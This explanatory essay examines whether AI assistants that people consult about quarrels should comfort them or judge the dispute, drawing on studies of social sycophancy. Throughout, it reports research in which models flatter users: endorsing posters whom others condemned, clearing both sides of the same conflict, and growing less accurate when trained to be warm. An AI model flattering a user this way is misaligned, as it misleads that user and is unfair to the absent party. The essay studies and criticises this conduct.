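# When an AI mediating interpersonal conflict should comfort and when it should adjudicate

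## How people bring their quarrels to AI assistants

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about quarrels with partners, relatives, friends and colleagues. Some want to calm down, some want to know who is right, and many want both without saying which should come first. Friends, therapists and mediators have customs about taking sides, but assistants have no such settled role, so the companies that build them must decide when they should support the person and when they should judge the dispute.

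Nadia and Owen, an invented couple, live together and keep joint savings. Owen lends £2,000 of that money to his brother without telling Nadia, and she finds out by reading his messages. That evening she describes what happened to an AI assistant and asks, "Did he betray me, or am I overreacting?"

There are at least three questions here, though she seems to offer a choice between two answers. Was it wrong of Owen to lend the money on his own? If it was, is betrayal the right word for it? And is her anger out of proportion? Owen may have done wrong and Nadia may still be overreacting, so answering the first question does not settle the last. She also leaves out a fourth question, whether she should have read his messages. At that hour, she may not want a ruling on any of them.

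An assistant comforts Nadia when it responds to her distress in a way that helps her feel heard and calmer, without ruling on the dispute. It might say, "Finding that in his messages must have been a shock, and it makes sense that you feel shaken. What has been the hardest part since?" It adjudicates when it judges who acted wrongly, or whose claim is better, and tells her so. It might say, "Owen was wrong to lend the money without asking you, because it belonged to you both. You were wrong to read his messages, but that was less serious."

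Suppose Owen had mentioned the loan a month earlier and Nadia had forgotten. The comforting reply would still be appropriate, since she is just as shaken, but the adjudicating reply would be unsound because it assumes he never told her. Comfort depends mostly on facts about Nadia, which she knows best, while a verdict (a stated judgment about who is at fault or what someone deserves) also depends on facts about Owen. If Owen did break an understanding between them, a sound verdict can give her what comfort cannot, which is a reason to ask for the money back and for a rule about the next loan. An assistant can support someone at one moment and evaluate the dispute a few lines later, so the choice recurs throughout a conversation.

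### One account, two accounts, two assistants

In the simplest setting, Nadia writes alone and the assistant has a one-sided account of the dispute. It can learn what she feels, what she believes Owen did, which words she chooses to describe it, and whether her story is consistent, but not what Owen would answer. His brother may have faced eviction, the couple may always have helped family without asking each other first, or Owen may have promised after an earlier loan never to do it again. Nadia could omit any of this without lying, because people leave out what they do not know and what seems too obvious to mention.

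In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, one participant described people as giving AI "a small snapshot of what's going on with them". The researchers thought that more context would not fully solve this problem, because such a conversation still lacks the exchange in which people explain themselves, hear a perspective that does not start from their own account, and perhaps revise what they think.

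The way a person tells the story can also change the reply. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared how the language models behind these assistants handled ambiguous social situations told in the first person and in the third, using 36 prompts of each kind, matched as closely as possible. The models went along with the narrative in 13 of the first-person prompts (36%) and 7 of the third-person ones (19%), and reversed it in 3 and 6 respectively. A gap of six prompts is too small to establish the size of the effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models also changed their verdicts about blame when the researchers changed the point of view but not the conflict itself. Reframing does not always help the narrator. In one scenario, the narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, although caffeine has made her anxious before.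 Small changes in framing altered the verdict, and nearly all the altered verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them.

An assistant that hears one side can still offer a guess about the other. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interviewee whom the researchers call Richard said an AI had suggested that his parents behaved as they did because they feared grief would overwhelm him. He had not considered this, and it made him more willing to talk to them. About half of the participants, though, reported little or no effect on their relationships. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) describes a husband, Keven Cotton, who used ChatGPT to work out how he and his wife might have misread each other in a disagreement. He credited therapy with enabling him to use it that way instead of looking for validation.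 Such guesses are useful as questions to take back to the other person. The assistant can ask Nadia whether Owen might have been protecting his brother from embarrassment, but it cannot check whether he was.

If Nadia and Owen share one conversation, the assistant can compare their accounts. They may agree about the sum, the date and the silence, and disagree only about whether the savings were meant for emergencies like the brother's. That agreement narrows the quarrel considerably but doesn't establish the facts, since both of them can be mistaken, and the assistant sees no bank statement unless one of them supplies it. It also can't tell from typed text whether Nadia is holding something back because Owen is reading over her shoulder. If Owen types faster and writes more, his version will take up more of the conversation, whatever its merits.

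Researchers have built chatbots for two people at once. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested one with 36 couples who were answering personal questions together, not quarrelling. One version only asked the questions. A second added choice, explanation and warmth for the person answering, and a third also prompted each partner to support the other. The second and third versions both deepened what people disclosed, but only the third reliably made partners feel closer. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment on disputes in which AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did.

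Some uses fall between these settings. After a spat with her boyfriend, the reporter in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) felt that the two of them could benefit from a mediator, but she was the one who turned to ChatGPT. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) talks to a person before mediation begins, to prepare them for meeting the other side. Its developers compared it with a human mediator in two studies of a conflict between roommates. Hearing only one side does less harm there because the other side will be heard later.

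In the third setting, Nadia consults her assistant and Owen consults his, perhaps the same product on two phones. Each assistant has only its own user's account and no information about the other conversation, not even that it exists. Nadia's assistant may tell her that Owen broke her trust, while Owen's may tell him that she invaded his privacy and that he did a decent thing for his brother. Each then believes that a neutral party has considered the quarrel and agreed with them.

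Researchers can imitate this by giving a model the same conflict twice, once from each side. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts warrant, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses "moral sycophancy" for affirming the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. The test material comes from Reddit posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask others whether they were in the wrong. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers paired 1,591 such conflicts with versions told from the opposing perspective and gave both to a model with a persona designed to be strongly sycophantic. The model told both sides they were not in the wrong in 998 of the pairs, or 63%.

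That measures how far a model will go when someone sets it up to please, and ordinary assistants may do much better. Clearing both people is also sometimes right, because in some quarrels nobody is at fault. But if Nadia's assistant tells her that Owen had no right to lend the money, and Owen's tells him that he did, at least one reply is wrong. The couple will not notice the contradiction unless they compare the replies.

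### What a friend, a mediator or an arbitrator may say about blame

People have long taken their quarrels to other people, and an assistant may resemble any of the several kinds of people they turn to. A friend is free to say who she thinks is to blame. She will often side with Nadia, who knows to allow for that. The friend may also know Owen and remember what happened the last time his brother needed money. A therapist who sees Nadia alone usually avoids judging a man she has never met. She works on how Nadia reacts and what Nadia wants to do, and she may ask uncomfortable questions about Nadia's own part in the quarrel. She would probably still speak plainly if the story involved violence or threats.

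Mediators normally hear both people. A facilitative mediator helps them talk and find their own solution, without giving an opinion on the merits. She might ask Owen what he thought Nadia would say if he told her about the loan, but would not tell him that he should have told her. An evaluative mediator also gives an opinion on the merits or proposes terms. She might say that a loan from joint savings calls for a joint decision, and that Owen should replace the £2,000 from his own account by the spring. The couple can reject her opinion or terms.

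An arbitrator's ruling usually binds the parties because they agreed beforehand to accept it. The arbitrator takes evidence from both and decides the claim before her, such as what Owen owes the joint account, and does not judge whether he is a good partner.

Nadia is asking for something close to an arbitrator's ruling, but as in a chat with a friend, the assistant has heard only her side and Owen has agreed to nothing. Unlike with a friend, she doesn't have years of acquaintance to help her judge how partial the assistant is. The roles of friend and arbitrator also blur more easily with an assistant than they do among people. Someone who wants sympathy and then a ruling would ordinarily go to two different people, or at least notice the change of tone, but Nadia can get both from the assistant within a minute, in the same even voice.

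### How many people ask

The newest usage figures come from an internal OpenAI document that Kashmir Hill reported on in The New York Times on 29 November 2026. According to Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), which describes the document, people ask for life advice in 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those conversations, or roughly 7% of the total, concern interpersonal relationships. The share about quarrels must be lower, since relationship advice presumably also includes questions about things like first dates.

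Other counts are much smaller. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, citing a study OpenAI released in 2025. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) puts personal guidance at about 6% of Claude conversations and relationships at 12% of those, or under 1% of the total. The 2025 study counted messages, whereas the internal document counts conversations, and their categories also differ, so comparing 1.9% with 7% reveals little about growth. Even 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is more than 47 million a day.

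*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found in a May 2026 survey of Americans that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for some social or personal purpose in the previous six months. This broad category includes people who only wanted to amuse themselves. Within this group, 29% (about one in thirteen of all adult internet users) had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships and 26% about problems in their work relationships, while 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people.

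Their written answers suggest that people want both comfort and adjudication. One respondent, who argues with a boyfriend about intimacy and never mentions it to friends, writes to ChatGPT because it "validates my feelings with reasoning". Another describes the relationship to a chatbot and then asks "how to fix it and what did I do wrong?" Across all their uses of AI, 65% of the group said they often or sometimes feel comforted afterwards, and 17% that they feel judged.

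Emotional support is a related use, but fewer people turn to chatbots for it than the Elon figures might suggest. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten use chatbots this way. In the same survey, the share among adults under 30 was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A YouGov poll cited by The Next Web found that 13% of US adults had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they had told no other person, which means no friend could offer them a second opinion on it.

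More people may also be consulting AI assistants while an argument is still going on, when they are probably least able to give a fair account of the other side. In CTV News' *Why you shouldn't turn to AI during a spousal argument* (2026), the psychologist Lisa Rowbottom reports that she sees more people turning to AI during arguments with their partners and thinks it complicates matters, though this is one clinician's impression.

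An assistant that answers Nadia can go wrong in three ways. The first is sycophantic validation, where it tells her she is right, about Owen or about what she plans to do next, when the facts do not support it. The second is an unfair verdict, where it finds Owen at fault without a proper basis, for example without his side of the story or without reasons he could answer. The third is a hidden judgment, which shapes the reply but is not stated in it. For example, if the assistant judges that Nadia is overreacting but offers her only breathing exercises and never says why, she cannot contest the judgment.

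## What comforting someone means, and how it differs from agreeing

Sycophantic validation is easy to mistake for comfort because one warm reply can do several things at once. An AI that tells Nadia, "You poor thing, of course you're furious, he went behind your back," is soothing her, calling her anger understandable and blaming Owen. A supportive reply can do at least five different things, and each depends on different facts.

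| What the reply does | Sample sentence to Nadia | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Soothes her | "You don't have to decide anything about Owen tonight." | She is upset, and nothing urgent is at stake |
| Validates her feeling | "It makes sense that you feel hurt, finding out like that." | Her feeling fits what she went through |
| Accepts her reading of events | "He kept quiet because he knew you'd say no." | Owen's reasons were the ones she suspects |
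| Approves what she did | "You were right to read his messages." | She had good enough grounds to look |
| Condemns Owen | "He's selfish, and he treats your money as his own." | Owen is like this in general, not just this once |

An assistant can soothe Nadia and validate her hurt on her word alone, but if it accepts her reading of events, it makes a claim about Owen's reasons. That claim doesn't call him wrong, but it nearly settles the verdict. If he kept quiet because he knew she would refuse, most people would conclude that he deceived her. So the assistant goes beyond comfort when it adopts her account of Owen, and it gives an explicit verdict when it approves of her conduct or condemns him.

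Sometimes a person's interpretation of what happened is already a moral judgment, so accepting it means giving a verdict. Nadia asked whether Owen betrayed her. An AI that begins its reply with "After a betrayal like this" has answered yes without seeming to consider the question.

Validation can also slip into a ruling. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who used AI for emotional support, found that in their chat transcripts the AI often called their feelings "totally understandable" or "completely normal". "Understandable" means that Nadia's feeling follows from what happened to her, and saying so comes close to what the philosopher Nel Noddings called receiving another person. Calling the feeling "completely normal" compares her with everyone else and, since she asked whether she was overreacting, tells her that she wasn't.

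### Two ways of measuring support

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) scores comfort and agreement separately in replies to posts about personal disputes. It uses one set of instructions to judge whether a reply shows understanding of the person's emotions, and another to judge whether the reply works within the person's assumptions or challenges them.

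*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed attempt to distinguish comforting from agreeing. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two models from other companies then scored the replies for nine behaviours, which statistical analysis sorted into three groups. "Soothe" covers validating emotions, calming the person and affirming their worth. "Reframe" covers offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction in general psychological terms, and disagreeing with the person about who is to blame. "Endorse" covers agreeing with their explanation of events, agreeing with their moral judgment, and escalating the emotion.

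Endorsement was almost unrelated to soothing, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The most soothing replies did not agree the most, so comforting someone is not simply a matter of agreeing with them. Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80% of replies, while the endorsing ones appeared in 19% to 40%.

The model was also more soothing in the role of a friend or a therapist than by default, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations respectively. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread; by convention a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) But the friend endorsed more than the default, by 0.21, and reframed slightly less, while the therapist reframed more, by 0.22, and endorsed slightly less. These last shifts are small. The friend's extra endorsement came mainly from stating other people's motives as fact and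 agreeing about blame, and the friend did not sound any angrier on the person's behalf. Posts that vented also drew more endorsement than posts that asked for advice, and Nadia's message does both.

Ninety-four American adults each read one post with its three replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend reply 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist reply 2.78 and the default reply 2.73, which is no reliable difference. They also showed no clear preference when asked which replies were desirable. But they were reading about somebody else's trouble, and a person in the middle of a quarrel might well prefer the friend reply.

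These readers also often missed endorsement. Two raters with clinical training had both found it in 30 instances, and a majority of lay readers spotted it in 18 of those, or 60%. The comparable figure for soothing was 86%. With so few instances, the true figure for endorsement could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The trained raters also disagreed with each other much more often about endorsement than about soothing, so the category itself may be part of the difficulty.

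The scoring guide does not quite fit a case like Nadia's. It has no separate category for approving of what someone did, and some approval could be scored as soothing because the guide counts praise for a person's choices as affirming their worth. Telling Nadia that it took courage to look at Owen's phone might earn a point for warmth. The guide's example of the deepest validation names "a deeper feeling of betrayal" that the person had not mentioned. Naming an unmentioned feeling may be perceptive in many conversations, but here it would supply the word Nadia was asking about.

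*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) instead uses a single scale that runs from critical through neutral, affirmative and sycophantic to hyper-sycophantic. About a thousand people read work or personal conflicts, followed by replies that an AI model had helped to write for each level. They saw more sycophancy at each higher level, with an especially steep rise between the affirmative reply, which supports the user to a limited extent, and the sycophantic one, which takes the user's side. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence peaked at the neutral or affirmative level and then fell. Perceived warmth mostly did the same, but in personal conflicts about relationships, like Nadia's, it rose again for the hyper-sycophantic replies.

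A reply such as "I can hear how much this hurts, and I don't think he betrayed you" is hard to place on a single scale. On Chi and colleagues' separate measures, it would score high for soothing and reframing and low for endorsement. On Yu and Rau's single scale, support and side-taking increase together, and a reply that challenges the user belongs at the cold end. The separate measures are more useful for deciding how to answer Nadia because they allow for an assistant that is kind and disagrees.

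The two studies also seem to conflict about whether people notice agreement. One likely reason is that Yu and Rau designed their replies to differ, and the sycophantic ones praised the user strongly, while Chi and colleagues' replies often expressed agreement in a measured tone. People may be good at noticing flattery but much worse at noticing a quiet remark like "he clearly doesn't respect you".

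Both studies rely partly on AI models as judges, which can make elementary mistakes about quarrels. In an example from *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a commenter tells a man that he is in the wrong and takes his girlfriend's fears seriously. The automated judge, given no explicit instruction about which person was the user, marked the comment as validating, although the person it validated was the girlfriend. A reply about a quarrel can always validate someone other than the user, so this error could inflate the figures for how often assistants validate their users.

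### Whether comfort helps after a quarrel

Comfort makes people feel cared for, but most of the experiments suggest that on its own it does little to make them less upset. None of the main experiments studied a couple's quarrel, so they are only a rough guide to Nadia's evening.

In *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012), 89 people watched a distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi camps, then discussed it with a friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had told each listener whether to be empathic or neutral, and whether to offer a more hopeful view, for instance that the footage had helped to change the law. Empathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but it also left them more upset by the film just after the conversation. They rated their upset at 7.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.2 for those with a neutral listener.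 Hearing the hopeful view made people less upset, both just after the conversation and when they watched the film again two days later. At the second viewing, those who had heard it rated their upset at 5.7 and the others at 7.1, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The effects of empathy had disappeared by then.

In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) asked 115 people to write about something stressful in their own lives. Some then received a sympathetic message, some a message about learning from the experience, and some nothing. Among those who had written about their deepest emotions, negative feeling averaged 1.64 on a five-point scale after the message about learning, 2.35 after the sympathetic one and 2.19 after no message. The two messages differed in effect by close to 0.9 standard deviations, yet people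 rated them as equally supportive. The message about learning also said "I admire the way you dealt with this situation", so some of its benefit may have come from approval.

*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 380 adults in China recalled a recent everyday upset, such as feeling misunderstood or left out, and discussed it with a chatbot over three turns. Both versions of the chatbot acknowledged the emotion. One then invited the person to consider another interpretation and choose a step to take, while the other kept reassuring them and encouraged them to come back. Negative feeling fell by about the same amount in both groups, 1.67 and 1.61 points out of seven. When people later had to cope with a new upsetting scenario without the AI, those whose chatbot had helped them rethink recovered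 better, by 0.54 standard deviations. Those who had received reassurance were more inclined to rely on the AI in future, by 0.65 standard deviations, which is not very surprising, since their chatbot had invited them to return.

Some evidence points the other way. *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation*, a small study of people sharing emotions in conversation, found that reframing had only a limited effect on mood, and suggests that the conversations may have been too short. Timing could be another obstacle. *Psychosocial consequences of sharing emotions* reports that people who have just had an upsetting experience stand by their first interpretation and do not feel ready to change it. This may apply to Nadia, who wrote to the assistant on the evening she found the messages.

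Research doesn't support the common belief that letting anger out gets rid of it, so that belief isn't a good reason for the assistant just to let Nadia talk. In two experiments, reported in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, Zech and Rimé (2005) found that people who talked about a bad experience felt they had benefited more than comparison groups did. But according to Nils and Rimé, talking had no significant effect on their recovery. Nils and Rimé also cite a review, covering both crying and the expression of anger, in which Kennedy-Moore and Watson call the benefits of venting a myth and conclude that the effect depends on what people express, to whom and how.

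How a listener responds can affect whether talking helps. Nils and Rimé describe a 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues in which people watched an upsetting film and then talked to a supportive listener, talked to one who challenged their view, talked alone, or didn't talk. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who didn't talk. *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2020) found something similar in online chats. Prompting people to see an event from a broader perspective left them with less negative feeling and a greater sense of closure than prompting them to recount the upsetting details.

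Co-rumination is psychologists' term for going over a problem together again and again. Drawing on Amanda Rose's 2002 study of friendships among girls and boys, Chi and colleagues describe it as support that can keep attention on what went wrong, reinforce the person's interpretation and intensify the feeling. They treat it as a comparison, since they examined only first replies and did not measure how anyone felt later. But an assistant could easily fall into it, whereas a friend would eventually get tired and change the subject. Asking Nadia "What has been the hardest part since?" is kind the first time, but by the tenth it mostly keeps her attention on the quarrel.

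This evidence supports adding some rethinking to comfort. It does not show that Nadia needs a verdict, since the helpful listener in these experiments never ruled on who was in the wrong in a dispute. If the assistant told Nadia that Owen was only protecting his brother, instead of asking whether he might have been, it would again be accepting a reading of events, this time in Owen's favour.

### When the feeling rests on a mistake

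Suppose again that Owen mentioned the loan a month ago and Nadia has forgotten. She is angry because she thinks he hid it. Telling her "It makes sense that you're angry he hid it from you" validates her anger but also confirms her mistake. "It makes sense that you were shocked when you saw those messages" avoids this because it ties her feeling to something that certainly happened rather than to her belief about Owen.

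*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that helps with such cases. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief or preference, the reply moves towards it, and the reply becomes less truthful or less careful as a result. Warmth alone isn't sycophantic. "It must be awful to be lied to" is sympathetic, but it would count as sycophantic because it takes the lie for granted. The researchers have tried their approach on only 48 items so far, so it isn't clear how consistently people could apply it.

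Sympathy that could be mistaken for agreement becomes more dangerous the further the belief is from the truth. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts from families of people who lost touch with reality while using chatbots. Relatives who read the conversations said that the person had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of their evidence that the assistant agreed with them. These reports describe extreme cases and don't show how often this happens. But if Nadia had decided that the loan was the first step in a secret plan to leave her, "That sounds frightening" would need a second sentence, such as "Nothing you've told me shows that he is planning to leave."

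Self-blame causes the opposite difficulty. Suppose Nadia writes, "It's my own fault. If I weren't so uptight about money, he would have told me." The assistant can say that this sounds like a painful thing to believe, but that doesn't change the belief that is hurting her. To comfort her properly, it has to disagree with her, which means making a judgment in her favour. In more serious cases, such as when someone thinks she deserved to be hit, it would be wrong not to tell her that she didn't.

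Chi and colleagues' scoring guide classifies "You didn't do anything wrong here" as a verdict that contradicts the person's own. Such contradictions group statistically with reframing, but they were also more strongly associated with soothing than the other reframing behaviours were. The category includes replies that defend someone the user has blamed, so the figures don't isolate self-blame, but they are consistent with the idea that being told you did nothing wrong is comforting.

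Comfort can't be entirely separated from judgment, then, but the judgment can be narrow. "Being careful with money doesn't make you responsible for what Owen chose not to tell you" addresses the thought that is hurting her, and it would probably still be true after the assistant heard from him. It assumes that he kept quiet, so if that were in doubt, the assistant should say "if he didn't tell you". "You did nothing wrong" goes too far because it also clears her of blame for reading his messages. If she feels guilty about reading them, her guilt may be partly deserved. The assistant could tell her that one bad decision on a bad evening doesn't make her a bad partner.

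### Do people hear "your anger makes sense" as "you are right"?

The distinction between comforting and agreeing is of limited use if people can't hear it. This is more of a concern with anger, because being angry with someone usually involves thinking that they did something wrong. While "Your sadness makes sense" accuses nobody, "Your anger makes sense" can easily sound like agreement that Owen deserves it.

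The evidence is indirect, but it mostly goes against the objection. In Chi and colleagues' study, when both trained raters found that a reply lacked a particular kind of endorsement, the majority of lay readers agreed 86% of the time. Lay readers were more likely to miss an endorsement than to see one that wasn't there. Yu and Rau's participants also distinguished limited support from taking sides.

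But these were calm people filling in questionnaires about someone else's conflict or an imagined one. Nadia is upset, has asked whether she is right, and has reason to hope for a yes. The families' accounts in Anderson and colleagues' paper suggest that people in a much worse state than hers can take sympathy as confirmation. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreement from an AI made people in conflicts surer that they were right, so it would matter if Nadia also took sympathy as confirmation.

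A better study would give people validating replies about their own quarrels and then ask what they think the assistant believes about the other person. Until someone runs that study, the assistant can easily reduce the risk of its comfort being mistaken for agreement by saying what it hasn't decided: "I can see why you're angry. I don't know enough yet to say whether Owen wronged you."

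## What happens when an assistant tells people they are right

If the assistant drops that caution and tells Nadia, "Yes, he betrayed you, and you're not overreacting at all," she may briefly feel better. But she still has to talk to Owen, and the answer could affect whether she listens to him and whether she thinks she owes him an apology for reading his messages.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of such agreement, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post about a quarrel, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Voters on r/AmITheAsshole had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time, but participants didn't know that. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real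 conflict from their own past over eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse or to disapprove of their actions.

The table shows how much difference endorsement made, compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
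| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled "AI" or "human" | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Repair meant apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things, or changing something about one's own behaviour. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. This may be because the endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

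People also rated replies that endorsed them 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the AI 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to go back to it with similar questions.

The effects were much smaller in real quarrels than in imagined ones, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own. It is also unclear how many people in the live chats were in the wrong. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some people who became surer of themselves may have been right to, and someone who did nothing wrong has little to apologize for. The experiments also measured what people intended just after reading or chatting, so they don't show whether anyone later reconciled.

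### Why a colder tone wouldn't help

Half of the replies in the first experiment had a warm, human-like style and half a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of them. People trusted the supposed human more and rated its replies higher, but endorsement changed their judgment just as much when they believed it came from a machine. So a notice reminding Nadia that she is talking to an AI would probably not protect her from this effect.

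People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected by its agreement, and participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is a particular danger with assistants. Nadia knows that her best friend is on her side, but she may treat the same opinion from an AI as an outsider's view.

If the harm comes from the verdict and not the warmth, as the result about tone suggests, the assistant can be warm to Nadia and still be fair to Owen. But saying "you were right to look" gently doesn't make it any safer.

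However, these experiments didn't test comfort without a verdict. Even the warm replies took a position on who was right. The researchers included no neutral version, but they report that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. This counts against the more hopeful evidence that people can tell comfort from agreement. If the assistant only soothes Nadia, she may think it agrees with her, so it has another reason to say openly that it hasn't decided.

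Warmth is more of a concern when developers train it into a model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They asked the models questions with known answers, including medical questions. On average, the warmer models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, though anger didn't reliably widen it. It was 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief, for example that London is the capital of France.

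Training on cold rewrites of the same replies had no such effect, so the cause is probably the warmth rather than the retraining itself. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that kindness and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that a model may learn to favour kindness. Their main tests used factual questions, and they have only early evidence that warm models are also too affirming about personal problems.

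The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply but kept its verdict fixed, while Ibrahim and colleagues changed the model, so its answers could change too. A kind tone alone probably doesn't mislead Nadia, but a model trained to be kind may be more likely to give her the wrong answer. Developers can apparently avoid this to some extent, since Chi and colleagues found almost no link between soothing and endorsing in a more recent model's replies.

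### Whether people would do better not to ask

Everyone in Cheng and colleagues' experiments received either an endorsing or a disapproving reply. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would have been better off without advice, and part of the difference between the two groups may come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without AI, and its results are more reassuring. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after chatting for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. The chatbot favoured their side, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting what they were already inclined to do.

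The chat brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, so it did not simply push them further the way they were leaning. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks that had a correct answer. These effects are small, but 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chat would drive people apart.

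More flattery did make the advice worse. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, 77% of the considerations it gave were supportive, and the convergence nearly disappeared. Even then, people ended up no further apart than those who hadn't used AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot supplies useful information and that people who are used to chatbots discount the flattery. This fits with the finding that choices converged less among people who used AI less than once a week.

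Few of the tasks resemble a quarrel. Participants estimated tax bills, forecast share prices and divided money between savings and investments. The closest tasks were probably deciding how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and how much of a prize the winner of a contest should give the loser. In those two tasks, the chatbot had a complete description of the problem, whereas Nadia's assistant has only what she tells it. Participants also weren't defending something they had already done to someone they loved. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have a stronger effect when people's identity is involved, and cite Cheng and colleagues' results as a sign of this.

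Their own analysis gives a more specific reason for caution. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and when a larger share of its arguments went against the person's leaning. In a quarrel, the assistant has hardly any facts that Nadia didn't supply, so it has less information to offset its flattery. It can still suggest reasons Owen might have had. To test whether that is enough, researchers could assign people in the middle of a quarrel to consult an ordinary assistant, an assistant that comforts without giving a verdict, or nobody.

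### How often assistants side with the user

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Qwen family. On 2,000 posts where the Reddit voters had condemned the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. They endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest behavior, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it 48% more often.

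The paper's headline finding is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero.

A forum vote is an odd way to decide who is wrong. The voters are whichever Reddit users happen to vote, and they too have heard only one side. The forum's question also conflates doing something bad with being a bad person. The human rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts where the voters had condemned the poster, so any disagreement with the voters counts as sycophancy. A model with no bias towards users would still score above zero if its standards were slightly more lenient than Reddit's.

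These objections make the 51% less exact but don't explain it away. People tend to tell such stories in their own favour, so if strangers still condemn the teller, the case against the teller is probably fairly strong. The models read the same post as the voters, so missing information can't explain why they were so much more lenient. Cheng and colleagues also report that their findings hold when paid crowdworkers set the standard instead of Reddit users. Some later studies depend less on the vote because they check whether a model clears both people in the same quarrel.

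The standard matters less for the experiments, in which agreement made people surer of themselves whether or not the voters were right. It matters more when developers use such votes to check whether a model has improved, because a model that criticized everyone would score well on posts the voters had condemned. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to reduce sycophancy and evaluates it partly against Reddit users' judgments. It reports excessive criticism alongside sycophancy to show the trade-off, and warns that Reddit's norms don't represent all cultures and that matching them doesn't establish which reply is best.

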